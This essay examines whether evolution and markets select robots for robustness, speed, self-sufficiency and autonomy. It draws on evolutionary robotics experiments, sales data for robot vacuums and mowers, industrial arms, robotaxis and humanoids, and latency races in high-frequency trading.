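Most robots in the maze could drive without collisions after fewer than 100 generations. Each had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other, and the scoring rule didn't specify which side should face forward. The best robots all drove with the six sensors in front, because those that drove the other way hit corners more often and left fewer copies.

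The best robots drove at only about half their top speed, and another 100 generations did not make them faster. When the experimenters raised the speed, the robots crashed more often because their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds. A robot travelling at 10 centimetres a second covers 3 centimetres between readings. The experimenters directly rewarded both efficient movement and avoiding collisions, a simple form of robustness, and selection balanced the two. Selection could not shorten the sensor delay because the genome did not control the sensors. A robot maker that can buy only one kind of sensor has the same problem, no matter how much its customers would pay for quicker reactions.

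The experiment with a charging area provides the best evidence here that selection can produce self-sufficiency. Each trial lasted 150 steps, but a full battery lasted only 50. The battery refilled instantly when the robot crossed a black patch in one corner, next to a light. The score included no reward for charging, and a robot scored little in the corner because it was close to the walls. But a robot that never recharged could score for only a third of the trial. After 200 generations, the best robots explored widely, returned with about a tenth of their charge left, and left the corner as soon as they had turned round.

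These robots recharged because it let them do more of the work that earned points, and McFarland's argument depends on this link. They also decided for themselves when to return, based on their battery level and location. Self-sufficiency and this limited autonomy both appeared without a direct reward. But the experimenters had provided the light, the charging area and the sensors needed to use them. Charging was also instant and carried no penalty, unlike a real recharge.

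A charge reserve of one tenth was enough in an arena where nothing unexpected happened, but a robot that left so little for the journey could easily get stranded in a house where someone might close a door. The robots had evolved to be self-sufficient in one environment, and nothing had tested whether they would remain so in others.

In the predator and prey experiment, speed mattered because scores depended on how long the prey avoided capture. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predator. The predator could see the prey from up to a metre away, but the prey could detect the predator only within half a centimetre. Each robot faced the best opponents from the previous five generations.

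Fast prey evolved first, followed by predators that could intercept them. In the run that Floreano and Keller describe in detail, some prey then began to wait and back away from an approaching predator. Later prey went back to driving fast along the walls, and predators evolved to wait against a wall until the prey ran into them. The prey then turned on the spot, which made it harder for a predator to approach from a side without sensors. Unlike the hypothetical courier companies, which kept buying faster sensors, these robots switched between fast and slow tactics as their opponents changed.

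The predators also lost the ability to avoid walls. Once they caught almost every prey before hitting a wall, selection for avoiding walls became weak. A commercial design could lose robustness in the same way. If all of a company's customers have smooth floors, it can fit cheaper wheels that jam on carpet without losing sales, at least until it enters a new market.

The experiments with tokens tested whether robots would help one another. A small token earned 1 point for the robot that pushed it to the white wall. A large token needed at least two robots to push it, but earned 1 point for every robot in the group of ten. When the arena contained only large tokens, cooperation evolved in all 20 runs. With both sizes, unrelated robots specialised in the small ones, because a large token earned a robot the same point and was harder to push. Groups of clones mostly pushed large tokens, even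 though this reduced the individual robot's own score, because a large token earned 10 points for the genome they shared and a small one earned only 1.

Signalling followed the same pattern. When robots used light to show where food was, they attracted competitors to it. Related robots evolved to signal despite this disadvantage, but unrelated robots selected as individuals never did. In both experiments, the set-up made the robots autonomous from the start. The scoring did not reward any of the four traits for its own sake.

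Robots of the same model may all run the same software, much like clones. If a warehouse operator judges them by how much the whole fleet delivers, competition could favour robots that give way to each other in a corridor, even when the one that waits loses time. Giving way to a competitor's robot would benefit a robot's own maker less, unless the customer required the two to work together.

### From simulation to hardware

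Evolving robots in hardware is slow. If every step in the charging experiment took 300 milliseconds, as the sensor updates did in the maze, 200 generations of 100 trials would take up to 250 hours. If the robots had used real batteries that took an hour to charge, two recharges per trial would have added 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years. The experiment therefore used simulated batteries, and many researchers simulate the entire robot.

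A controller that works well in simulation may fail on a real robot, a problem known as the reality gap. Floreano and Keller explain that simulations can leave out relevant physics, and that evolving robots can come to depend on peculiarities of the surroundings in which they are selected. For example, the predators that waited by a wall were hard to detect because their bodies reflected less infrared light than the white walls did, so the tactic might fail in a room with darker walls.

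Selection can favour the less robust of two designs if the simulation leaves out real-world noise. Suppose controller A keeps a cleaning robot 1 centimetre from the wall and controller B keeps it 3 centimetres away. In a simulation with perfect sensors, A cleans 100 square metres an hour and B cleans 95, so selection keeps A. If real sensors can be wrong by 2 centimetres, A keeps hitting the wall and cleans only 60 square metres an hour, while B still cleans 95. Selection would have kept B if the simulation had included realistic sensor errors.

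Floreano and Keller list several remedies:

- test each robot in several environments, with different lighting or floors, for instance
- add random variation to the parts of the simulation that may be inaccurate
- test controllers on real robots from time to time and use the results to correct the simulation
- let each robot adapt during its own lifetime

Varied environments and added noise protect only against problems researchers anticipated, while real machines also expose unexpected ones. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, adds that real robots differ slightly from one another in their motors, wheels and sensors. Manufactured units vary in the same way, so a design that works only in a perfect unit would lead to many returns.

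Researchers have also evolved robots' bodies. In Karl Sims's simulation, creatures made of blocks competed for control of a cube, and some won by covering it with a segment too heavy for the opponent to move. Lipson and Pollack, the makers of the printed robots, ran 300 generations of simulated machines, selecting them for the distance they moved, and then manufactured only the best ones.

In *Embodied artificial evolution* (2012), Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk contrast such methods with a stronger kind of physical evolution, in which reproduction creates new bodies and selection eliminates old ones. Many experiments with real robots don't qualify, because they replace only the software.

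John Long's team evolved the tail of a physical robot called Tadro, a swimmer modelled on a tadpole. As Winfield describes it, the genome set the tail's length and stiffness, and the team made each new tail by hand from gelatine. Three robots competed in each of ten generations. The score rewarded reaching a light quickly, circling it closely, swimming fast and wobbling little, so the team selected for speed directly. They concluded that a stiffer tail increases thrust and swimming speed. Evolving the tail in hardware avoided the reality gap, but the experiment was small. It also began with a robot that already had a tail and could swim, so it could show how a backbone might improve but not how one might first evolve.

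In 2015 a team led by Fumiya Iida at the University of Cambridge automated the construction of robots. A robot arm, called the mother, assembled small robots from plastic cubes containing motors, measured how far each one travelled, and used the results to choose the next batch of designs. After ten generations of ten robots, the fastest moved more than twice as fast as the best of the first generation. The experimenters selected directly for movement, and the small robots could not build anything themselves. The process resembles a factory testing its products and revising their design without customers choosing among them.

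Fully physical reproduction is much harder. Eiben and colleagues noted in 2012 that no available technology could reproduce complex working parts. They also warned that an evolving robot population could be hard to keep from dying out or growing out of control. This risk helps explain why some researchers want people to control robot reproduction.

By 2024, according to Winfield, researchers preferred to combine simulation with regular tests on real robots, because evolution entirely in hardware was still very expensive. He also describes newer work with real robots that models death, rebirth and breeding in a randomly varying landscape. Changing conditions make it harder for a design to succeed by exploiting one feature of its surroundings, so such experiments could test robustness better than those in a fixed arena.

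### The cost of energy independence

All the robots that recharged in these experiments relied on a charger provided by people. The EcoBot series from Bristol shows how much a robot may have to give up to do without one. Engineers, rather than evolution, gave EcoBot II its ability to run on flies. They made energy independence their goal and accepted the drawbacks. The bacteria in its fuel cells produced so little power that the robot had to store energy and move in short bursts, covering only centimetres an hour. EcoBot III, which followed in 2010, could also take in its own food and get rid of the waste, but this required still more equipment.

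A robot that moves 10 centimetres an hour needs 50 hours to cross a five-metre room, so a cleaning robot with a charging dock is a better choice wherever there is a wall socket. The EcoBot approach suits only jobs as slow as SlothBot's forest monitoring, in remote places with organic matter but too little light for solar panels.

### Scores without customers

Winfield compares evolutionary robotics to animal husbandry and argues that it models artificial selection, not natural selection. He mentions experiments by Bredeche and Montanier, in simulation and with real robots, in which the environment drove selection. But he thinks building a robotic model of natural selection in biology is still a very significant challenge.

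The experiments in Lausanne show that selection can produce self-sufficiency, and a sensible balance between speed and safety, without anyone planning how the robots will achieve it. They don't show that customers would select for the same traits, because none of the scores depended on buyers, prices, warranty claims or rival companies that might copy the winner.

Adding a penalty to the selection criteria can change which designs evolve. In a simulation by Clune, Mouret and Lipson that Winfield describes, neural networks evolved to recognise patterns on a grid of eight pixels. When the researchers selected only for performance, the networks adapted slowly to new environments. When they also penalised connections, the networks evolved separate modules and adapted faster, even though adaptability wasn't rewarded. Pressure to cut costs could have similar side effects in commercial robots. For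 example, a maker might use standard modules to save money and find that they are also easier to replace.

Costs can also remove a trait that selection on performance alone would keep. Suppose a robot that recharges itself scores 90 points in a trial and costs 60 dollars, while one that cannot recharge scores 30 and costs 15. An experimenter who looks only at the score would breed from the first robot. Someone with 60 dollars could buy four of the cheaper robots, which would score 120 points in total.

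## Evidence from civilian robot markets

In 2001 the Swedish company Electrolux launched the Trilobite, a robot vacuum cleaner that drove back to its own charger and cost well over $1,000. A year later the American company iRobot launched the Roomba for about $200, but its owner had to plug it in. According to a sworn statement by iRobot's finance chief, *Declaration of Karian Wong in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Wong, 2025), the company sold more than 2 million Roombas in two years. iRobot began adding charging docks in 2004, and nearly every robot vacuum now has one. Buyers seem to have wanted a robot that charged itself, but only once this feature added little to the price.

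The records for vacuum cleaners, factory arms, driverless taxis and humanoid robots differ greatly in how well they separate the effect of a trait from the effects of price, government support and other causes.

### Robot vacuum cleaners

After docks, makers improved navigation. Early Roombas moved around a room more or less at random. In 2010 another American company, Neato, sold a robot that mapped the room with lidar, which measures distances with a laser. iRobot introduced camera-based mapping in 2015. A map gives the robot more control over its route, and lidar also works in the dark, which makes the robot more robust. In 2018 iRobot introduced a dock that sucks the dust out of the robot. This adds to self-sufficiency, since the owner changes a bag now and then instead of emptying a bin after every few runs.

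*The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, concludes that Chinese companies won customers by bringing self-emptying docks, obstacle recognition and good navigation to low- and mid-priced models. IDC (2025) ranked iRobot fifth in the world in the first quarter of 2025, with 9.3 per cent of units, against 19.3 per cent for the Chinese company Roborock. Xu (2025) reported that Chinese suppliers held all top five places over the first nine months of the year. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December.

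The timing of iRobot's decline helps separate the possible causes. The revenue figures below come from Manufacturing Dive for 2021, Quartz for 2023 and 2024, and OPB's *Roomba maker files for bankruptcy, weighed down by debt and tariffs* (2025) for the last row. Most of the events come from Wong's statement.

| Year | iRobot's revenue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Nearly $1.6 billion | Pandemic demand peaks and costs begin to rise |
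| 2023 | $891 million | Regulators examine Amazon's 2022 agreement to buy iRobot, which borrows $200 million |
| 2024 | $682 million | The Amazon deal ends in January, and iRobot cuts its staff by about 40 per cent |
| 2025 | Down 33 per cent in the US in the latest quarter before the filing | The US imposes new tariffs, and iRobot files for bankruptcy |

About three quarters of the fall in iRobot's revenue between 2021 and 2024 had happened by the end of 2023. The collapse of the Amazon deal and the tariffs of 2025 came too late to cause that part. The end of the pandemic boom probably explains some of it. The long wait for regulators to rule on the deal may also have contributed, if it kept iRobot from changing course.

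IDC's analyst blames iRobot's robots, because the company stayed with cameras, which navigated less consistently in real homes and lighting. iRobot eventually reached a similar view. Wong states that the company responded to its rivals by adding lidar and lowering prices relative to production costs. Demand recovered somewhat, though profits suffered. The recovery could owe more to the lower prices than to lidar, so this is only an approximate before-and-after test of lidar.

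Price alone is a poor explanation of which robot vacuums people bought. The average selling price rose by $14 in the year to early 2025, according to ChannelWise, so buyers as a group were not simply moving to the cheapest machines. IDC faulted iRobot for charging premium prices while rivals sold better-equipped robots for less. If IDC is right, buyers cared about both features and price.

Regional market shares also suggest that a robot's features don't fully explain its success. By Wong's figures, iRobot held about 65 per cent of the household robot market in Japan in 2024, 42 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in key markets of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Differences in how well Roombas navigated can't explain gaps this large, so brand, shops and the strength of local rivals must account for much of the variation.

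Colin Angle, who co-founded iRobot, offers another explanation. He told Fortune (2025) that iRobot lost its early lead in China because the country gave its own companies a protected market in which to learn the business. China also gave consumers discounts of up to 20 per cent on some domestic products. Protection at home doesn't directly explain why people in other countries bought Chinese robots, such as those made by Roborock, which ranked first in both the United States and Germany in 2025, according to IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026). But it could have helped indirectly, by giving Roborock the volume to build good robots cheaply.

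Debt and tariffs explain iRobot's bankruptcy better than they explain its loss of customers. The company expected the new tariffs to cost it more than $23 million in 2025. That was only about 3 per cent of the previous year's revenue but 16 per cent of the gross profit, and iRobot still owed about $190 million on its loan. Most likely, iRobot lost buyers to robots that offered more for the money and then could not recover because of its debts, though a richer company with the same robots might have survived.

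iRobot's design lineage survived the company's failure. Under the bankruptcy plan, Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that already built most of iRobot's vacuum cleaners, took over the company. OPB reports that Picea also sells robots under its own brand and lists other brands, such as Shark and Anker, on its website. When competing brands use the same factory, a feature can spread because the factory offers it to all of them. Docks would then become universal with less selection by buyers than one would infer from the shipment figures.

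Makers also have a reason not to make robots fully self-sufficient. iRobot sells replacement dust bags, mop pads, filters and cleaning fluid, so a robot that never needed anything from its owner would bring in less money after the sale. Many of its robots' features also run on the company's cloud service, so the robots depend on their maker as well as their owners, and an animal has no equivalent of either.

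These records provide little evidence about long life or quick reactions. iRobot's standard warranty lasts one year, and a subscription plan, now closed to new customers, let members upgrade after three. These terms suggest that customers don't insist on a robot that lasts twenty years, but shipment counts don't show how long robots last. Robot vacuums mostly replace their owners' unpaid housework, so sales figures don't show whether professional cleaners lost work.

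### Lawn mowers without a wire

Robot mowers provide a clearer case of one design displacing another. Older models stay on the lawn by sensing a wire that someone has to lay around its edge. Newer ones navigate by satellite signals, cameras or lidar. IDC counted 1.32 million wire-free mowers in 2025, or 66.2 per cent of shipments. Their sales rose by 182.4 per cent in a year, while sales of boundary-wire mowers fell by 10.1 per cent.

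Those figures are enough to fill in the replicator equation. Working backwards, wire-free mowers had 38.4 per cent of the market in 2024. Their growth factor was 2.824, that of the wired models was 0.899, and the average was 1.638:

new share = 0.384 × 2.824 / 1.638 = 0.662

The wire-free design therefore had about three times the fitness of the wired one. Wire-free mowers went from well under half of sales to two thirds in a single year, whereas the better design in the hypothetical market of 20-hour and 10-hour cleaning robots needed about 13 years to rise from a tenth of sales to half.

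A wire-free mower works in a garden that nobody has prepared for it, which is a form of robustness, and it usually plans its own route, which is a form of autonomy. IDC attributes the switch partly to easier installation and better navigation. But it also mentions the low costs of Chinese supply chains, and the six leading wire-free brands are all Chinese. If wire-free mowers also cost less for what they do, then some of their threefold advantage comes from cheaper manufacturing. Comparing wired and wire-free mowers from the same company at the same price would show how much.

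Mowers that work unattended also don't need to be fast. Payne (2009), in *Of thresholds and the forces that drive change*, similarly described tractors as big machines designed to finish a job as quickly as possible, and wanted to replace them with intelligent ones that work carefully and continuously. A tractor driver must be paid for as long as the job takes, which creates pressure for speed. That pressure weakens once one person can look after many machines. Autonomy and speed may therefore be substitutes in some markets, with selection for one weakening selection for the other.

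Pool-cleaning robots offer mixed evidence that markets select for self-sufficiency. IDC estimated that cordless models had a 55 per cent share among robots for in-ground pools in 2025. A corded robot never runs out of power, while the owner of a cordless one usually has to lift it out of the water and charge it. Buyers apparently accepted this extra work to be rid of the cable.

### Industrial arms

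By number in use, the standard factory robot is one of the most successful robot designs. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year before, and installed over 600,000 new ones, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The standard factory robot has no energy supply of its own and makes few decisions. In a typical installation, fitters bolt the arm to the floor, connect it to the mains and fence it off, and engineers program its movements.

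The arms in this count resemble one another partly because of how the count defines a robot. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses a standard that defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes of movement. A machine that decided for itself what to make would hardly fit that definition. The statistics are still enough to refute the claim that every successful robot must be autonomous and self-sufficient, but they can't show that autonomous arms would have failed, because factories have had so few to choose from.

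McFarland could reply that the arm supports his argument, since a mains cable gives it perfect access to energy. He would be right about access to resources, but a robot can succeed in this market without being able to obtain energy for itself, because the building supplies it. A battery and a docking routine would add cost to an arm that always stays plugged in.

Robustness and speed are easier to defend. The International Federation of Robotics expects arms to remain central to manufacturing because factory tasks are repetitive and require millimetre precision at high speed. But an arm can move fast without reacting fast. It can weld a car door in seconds by repeating a program, without responding to anything around it. If a door arrives in the wrong position, the arm may run the program at the same speed and miss the door. Factories clearly pay for short cycle times, but this is weak evidence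 for speed of reaction as defined here.

The count of robots in use is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the federation has traditionally estimated it by assuming that an arm is retired after twelve years. The 5 million figure partly rests on this assumption, so it would not reflect a sudden change in reliability. Repair records would be better evidence, but factories and manufacturers rarely publish them.

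Some arms, called collaborative robots or cobots, work without a fence. They share a space with people and limit their force or slow down when someone comes close. A factory that buys one needs no fence and less floor space but gives up some speed. Fenced arms and cobots both sell, which suggests that an arm needs neither a fence nor the highest speed to succeed.

Even a large shift in sales between suppliers may not show which robot traits buyers preferred. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total. Chinese manufacturers sold 15 per cent more there than the year before, but their share fell from 57 to 55 per cent because foreign suppliers' sales grew by about 27 per cent. Foreign robots may have been more reliable, or car factories with long-standing foreign suppliers may have happened to expand. The federation sorts robots by country and supplier,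 which doesn't show how often they break down.

Wages partly explain where robot arms are installed. South Korea has 1,066 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, about seven times the world average of 152, and Singapore and Germany come next. The federation expects high wages and labour shortages to keep demand growing. But wages alone do not explain why more than half of new installations are in China, where government policy and a huge manufacturing sector must also matter.

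*Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* presents robots as a remedy for labour shortages, as one would expect from the federation, a trade body. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that in the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent. At least in that country and period, robots took over jobs that people held. A factory in a region with an ageing workforce may well be using robots to fill jobs that people have left, but an estimate for the whole economy can't identify such cases.

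Mobile robots have to carry their energy. Sales of professional service robots, such as those that carry goods or clean offices, rose by 24 per cent to almost 250,000 in 2025, by the federation's count, and transport and logistics accounted for 117,000 of them. Sales of industrial arms grew by 11 per cent. A robot that carries crates across a warehouse and an arm that welds doors do different jobs, so the growth of one takes few customers from the other. The difference in growth therefore doesn't show that mobile robots are displacing fixed ones.

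### Robotaxis

Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Cruise stopped carrying passengers in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo estimates that they had 841 (82 per cent) fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That works out to about 185 such crashes for Waymo (0.7 per million miles) and about 1,025 for human drivers (3.8 per million miles). The estimated reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse was 95 per cent.

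The company produced this analysis itself. It also chooses where its cars drive and can keep them off roads they handle badly, although it tries to correct for this by comparing similar driving. Still, a gap of more than five to one over such a distance is too large to attribute to chance.

Cruise also published favourable figures, claiming in 2023 that its cars had 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions over their first million driverless miles. Cruise and Waymo counted different kinds of crash against different benchmarks, so the percentages don't show which had the safer car. At Waymo's present rate, a million miles would produce less than one crash with an injury. A company that has driven so few miles can have excellent statistics and still not know how its cars behave in the rarest situations.

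In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. The car's response showed a lack of robustness, but management also handled the regulator badly, and a more open company with the same car might have kept its permits.

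Passengers could hardly have applied this pressure themselves, because injury crashes are too rare for riders to tell a safe taxi from a slightly dangerous one by experience. At 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, someone who rode 20 miles a day would go almost two centuries, on average, before being in one. Selection for safety in this market therefore has to come through published figures, news reports and permits.

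The available figures don't show a clear difference between Cruise and Waymo in how much remote assistance their cars needed. Kyle Vogt, then the head of Cruise, said in 2023 that people assisted its cars remotely for 2 to 4 per cent of their driving time. At Waymo, the number of agents on duty is 2.3 per cent of the number of cars when every car is on the road. These measures differ, since an agent on duty may have nothing to do, and Waymo's fleet had had two more years to improve. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that Cruise failed because its cars needed much more help.

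The full cost per trip, including vehicles, repairs, charging, cleaning, insurance and remote staff, would be more informative, but neither company has published it in a form that would allow a comparison. Without that figure, Waymo's growth shows that people want the rides and that Alphabet is willing to provide them, but not that the taxis earn back what they cost, which was the test McFarland set for his robot watchman. Both taxi companies depended on wealthy parent companies that could fund them while waiting for a return, and General Motors decided to stop funding Cruise.

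Both companies' cars drove themselves, so competition between them could not select for autonomy. The relevant competition is with taxis that have drivers. Waymo has gained riders in that competition, but it hasn't shown whether autonomy makes a taxi cheaper to run. Self-sufficiency seems to matter little, since people at depots can plug in and clean the cars.

These figures also don't show whether the taxis displaced drivers. Some rides surely replace trips with a taxi or app-based driver, while others replace unpaid driving. For example, Waymo now lets teenagers ride alone in several cities, and it quotes a mother in Nashville who says the service took a burden off her as a parent. To measure the loss of paid work, researchers would need to follow drivers' hours and earnings in cities before and after the robotaxis arrived.

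### Humanoid robots

Industrial and professional customers worldwide bought about 7,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' first count, reported in The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). That is little more than 1 per cent of the number of industrial arms that factories installed that year. The sales figure also overstates how much work the robots do. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said that many of the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers were running pilots with anywhere from a few robots to a few dozen in each plant.

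Selling a robot to a research laboratory does not show that it can do factory work, such as moving boxes. McFarland distinguished marketed robots from laboratory toys, but many humanoids are currently both. They sell for reasons that have little to do with finding energy or surviving years of work, so their makers can grow for some time with designs that would fail in a warehouse.

The logistics company GXO began paying for Agility's Digit robots in 2024 to move containers at a warehouse in Georgia. This is better evidence than a robot running or boxing at a show, because a customer can end the contract if the robot doesn't do enough. But it is hard to tell from one contract which trait the customer paid for, and an early adopter may be paying partly to learn about the technology.

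Battery life seriously limits how long a robot can work. The Chinese company Unitree lists about two hours for its small G1 humanoid, while the American company Figure claims about five for its third model. A robot that runs for two hours and then recharges for one can work at most 112 of the 168 hours in a week, fewer than the 120 that Agility assumed when it compared Digit with a human worker. If the robot instead swapped its own battery in three minutes, it could work almost 164 hours. UBTech, another Chinese company, demonstrated such a swap with its Walker S2 in 2025.

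This is the clearest sign among humanoids that engineers are moving towards self-sufficiency as McFarland expected, by improving robots' access to energy rather than simply giving them more of it. So far, though, it shows only that companies have redesigned their robots. The companies expect customers to want robots that work through the night, but too few customers have chosen between battery swapping and charging to show whether the companies are right. In a factory staffed on every shift, workers could also change the batteries by hand.

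Remote operation makes it harder to judge autonomy. When the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in 2025, it told buyers that its staff could remotely guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. A satisfied customer might be paying for the operator's skill. The federation counts a humanoid only if it works autonomously in surroundings designed for people, so its figures can't show that buyers prefer autonomous humanoids to remotely controlled ones.

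Industrial buyers may care more about performance and running costs. The federation argues in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* that humanoids will have to match ordinary automation in cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs. That would favour robust, fast machines and, if legs proved unnecessary, machines fixed to the floor. Bank of America nevertheless expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, though such forecasts reflect what investors hope buyers will choose. So few humanoids are doing productive work that it is too early to look for their effect on employment.

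### Firms that failed with good robots

These records cover only robots that reached the market in large enough numbers to be counted. Looking only at survivors can make a useless feature seem valuable, an error called survivorship bias. Suppose 20 companies start making cleaning robots, and 16 of them fit a certain sensor. After ten years, five companies are left, four with the sensor and one without. The sensor made no difference, because companies with and without it survived at the same rate, one in four. But someone who saw only the survivors might think it helped, because four of the five have it.

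Neato's failure in the vacuum market is hard to explain by navigation alone. Its robots found their own dock and mapped rooms by lidar years before iRobot's did, so it had the kind of navigation that IDC blames iRobot for lacking. Its German owner, Vorwerk, closed it in 2023. Chinese companies did well with lidar where Neato failed, which suggests that lidar needed a low price and frequent new models to succeed. IDC's account is compatible with this, since it credits the leading companies with several product releases a year.

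In 2012 Rethink Robotics, an American company co-founded by Rodney Brooks, introduced a two-armed factory robot called Baxter. Unlike the usual factory arm, Baxter could work beside people without a fence. A worker could teach it a task by moving its arms, which made it easier to redeploy than an arm that needs a programmer. Springs in its joints made it safer but less precise. The company closed in 2018 after a planned sale fell through. Working without a fence does not seem to explain Baxter's failure, because the Danish company Universal Robots sold far more arms that could do the same. Baxter may have failed because it was not precise enough, and other firms might have found the money to improve its precision.

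Cruise and iRobot bring to four the number of companies that failed or left the business even though their robots worked well enough to sell or carry passengers. Each had at least two of the four traits to a fair degree. Each ran out of money, or had an owner who lost patience, while another company's similar robot was still attracting customers. A trait can therefore help a design even when the company that built it disappears, and a list of today's leading companies would hide this.

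The four companies are an unrepresentative sample because they were famous enough for their failures to make the news. A maker that spent too much on a tougher body and never finished its first model would not appear in shipment figures or court records. The proportion of failures among sturdy or independent robots could be much higher than these examples suggest.

### How the traits fared

In the table, "favoured" means that designs with the trait gained ground and that the trait is a plausible reason. "Neutral" means that designs did well without it. "Penalised" would mean that they lost ground because of it.

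| Market | Robustness | Speed of reaction | Self-sufficiency | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaners and mowers | Favoured for navigation; unknown for long life | Unknown | Favoured when cheap | Favoured |
| Industrial arms | Favoured, though repair records are scarce | Unknown; fast movement favoured | Neutral | Neutral |
| Robotaxis | Favoured, partly by regulators | Unknown | Neutral | Favoured by riders; effect on profit unknown |
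| Humanoid robots | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

No trait is marked "penalised", which may be due to survivorship bias. A product ruined by too much of a trait soon disappears from the market, and the evidence is lost. The Trilobite comes closest to an exception, but its price explains its failure better than its ability to dock does.

No civilian robot market clearly shows whether competition favors faster reactions. A robotaxi must brake quickly when a child runs into the road, so its low crash rate presumably depends on fast reactions. But crash figures reflect both how quickly the car responds and how well it decides, and a car that braked immediately for every plastic bag would react quickly but drive badly. Clear evidence would have to come from a market where companies measure response times and lose business when their robots respond too slowly.

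Four markets are too few to establish a general rule, even if they all agreed. If no trait made any difference and a coin toss decided whether each market favoured each trait, a given trait would be favoured in all four markets one time in 16. With four traits, the chance of this happening to at least one would be about 23 per cent. An observer who looked for patterns first and explanations afterwards would therefore quite often find a pattern that was due to chance.

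The coin-toss comparison overstates the evidence because it treats the markets as independent. The same fall in the price of batteries, cameras and lidar changed all of them within a few years, and Chinese factories supply several. If cheap lidar makes good navigation common in vacuum cleaners, mowers and taxis, that is closer to one event than to three. A convincing test would need many more markets, with a prediction made for each before anyone looked at the sales. However, the 5 million robot arms that run on mains power are enough to reject the rule that a successful robot must feed itself, because a universal rule fails if it has even one counterexample.

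## Evidence from trading systems and military drones

Stock exchanges time competing machines to the millionth of a second, and a trading program that reacts after a competitor may earn nothing. Trading therefore allows a test of selection for reaction speed that civilian robot markets don't. Trading programs have no body to wear out and no battery to charge, so they provide no evidence about self-sufficiency and little about robustness. The war in Ukraine provides evidence about physical machines, since both armies have built huge numbers of drones while trying to disable the other side's.

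Competing against a rival that adapts is different from competing for buyers. A cleaning robot that runs for 20 hours without help stays just as useful to its owner when another company releases a 30-hour model. But a trading program that wins every race starts to lose them all once its only rival becomes faster than it, even though the program itself hasn't changed. Its owner then has to pay for an upgrade too, like the two robot owners who kept renting faster sensors.

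Customers keep the benefit when all cleaning robots improve, but when two competing trading programs both get faster, the money spent on speed is wasted unless someone other than their owners gains from it.

### How a stale price becomes a prize

A market maker is a firm that posts standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose one offers units of a share-index fund at £100.00, and the same index then jumps in Chicago, so that each unit is worth £100.05. Until the firm cancels its offer, whoever buys first gains 5 pence a unit. Every trader can see the jump and understands it, so the gain goes to the fastest, who needs no skill at forecasting. Traders call this sniping, or latency arbitrage.

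The race would continue even if all the computers were equally fast, because most exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, so somebody always comes first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blamed this rule for the race. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) explains that if six equally fast firms see the news and one of them posted the offer, its message to cancel arrives before the other five firms' messages to buy only one time in six. To cover its losses, that firm has to widen its spread, the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells, which raises costs for investors who were never in the race.

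Budish and colleagues studied price differences between a Chicago futures contract on the S&P 500 index and a fund that tracks the same index. They found that competition had made opportunities to profit from these differences harder to catch, but no smaller or rarer. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the typical profit stayed about the same. A system that took 50 milliseconds to act would have caught more than half of the opportunities in 2005 but fewer than half in 2011. Budish and colleagues estimated that trading on these differences was worth about $75 million a year.

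### Counting the races in London

Ordinary market data include the trade that won a race but not the attempts that failed. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021; journal version 2022) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, including the error messages that the exchange sent to the losers. The records covered 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages.

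They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share at the same price, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second participant could not have been responding to the first.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Races in each FTSE 100 share | 537 a day, or about one a minute |
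| Winner's lead over the first loser | Most often 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | 22 per cent |
| Average value of a race in a FTSE 100 share | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82 per cent |
| Cost, spread over all trading | £42 for every £1 million traded |
| Total prize in UK shares | About £60 million a year |

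Chance can't explain the number of races. If messages had arrived at random, each FTSE 100 share would have had at most about four such coincidences a day, or 13 if the whole day had been as busy as its busiest half-hour.

In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one, because small random delays in the exchange's equipment changed their order. Once the leading firms are only a few microseconds apart, luck therefore decides some races, and selection between the firms weakens.

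The six firms that won most of the races to take stale offers also lost most of them, so losing a race does not show that a firm is slow. Slow firms mostly stayed out of these races but remained in the market. Traders outside the top six supplied 58 per cent of the offers taken in races. A firm needed extreme speed to earn money by taking stale offers, but a slower firm could survive if its spreads were wide enough to cover its losses when others took its own stale offers.

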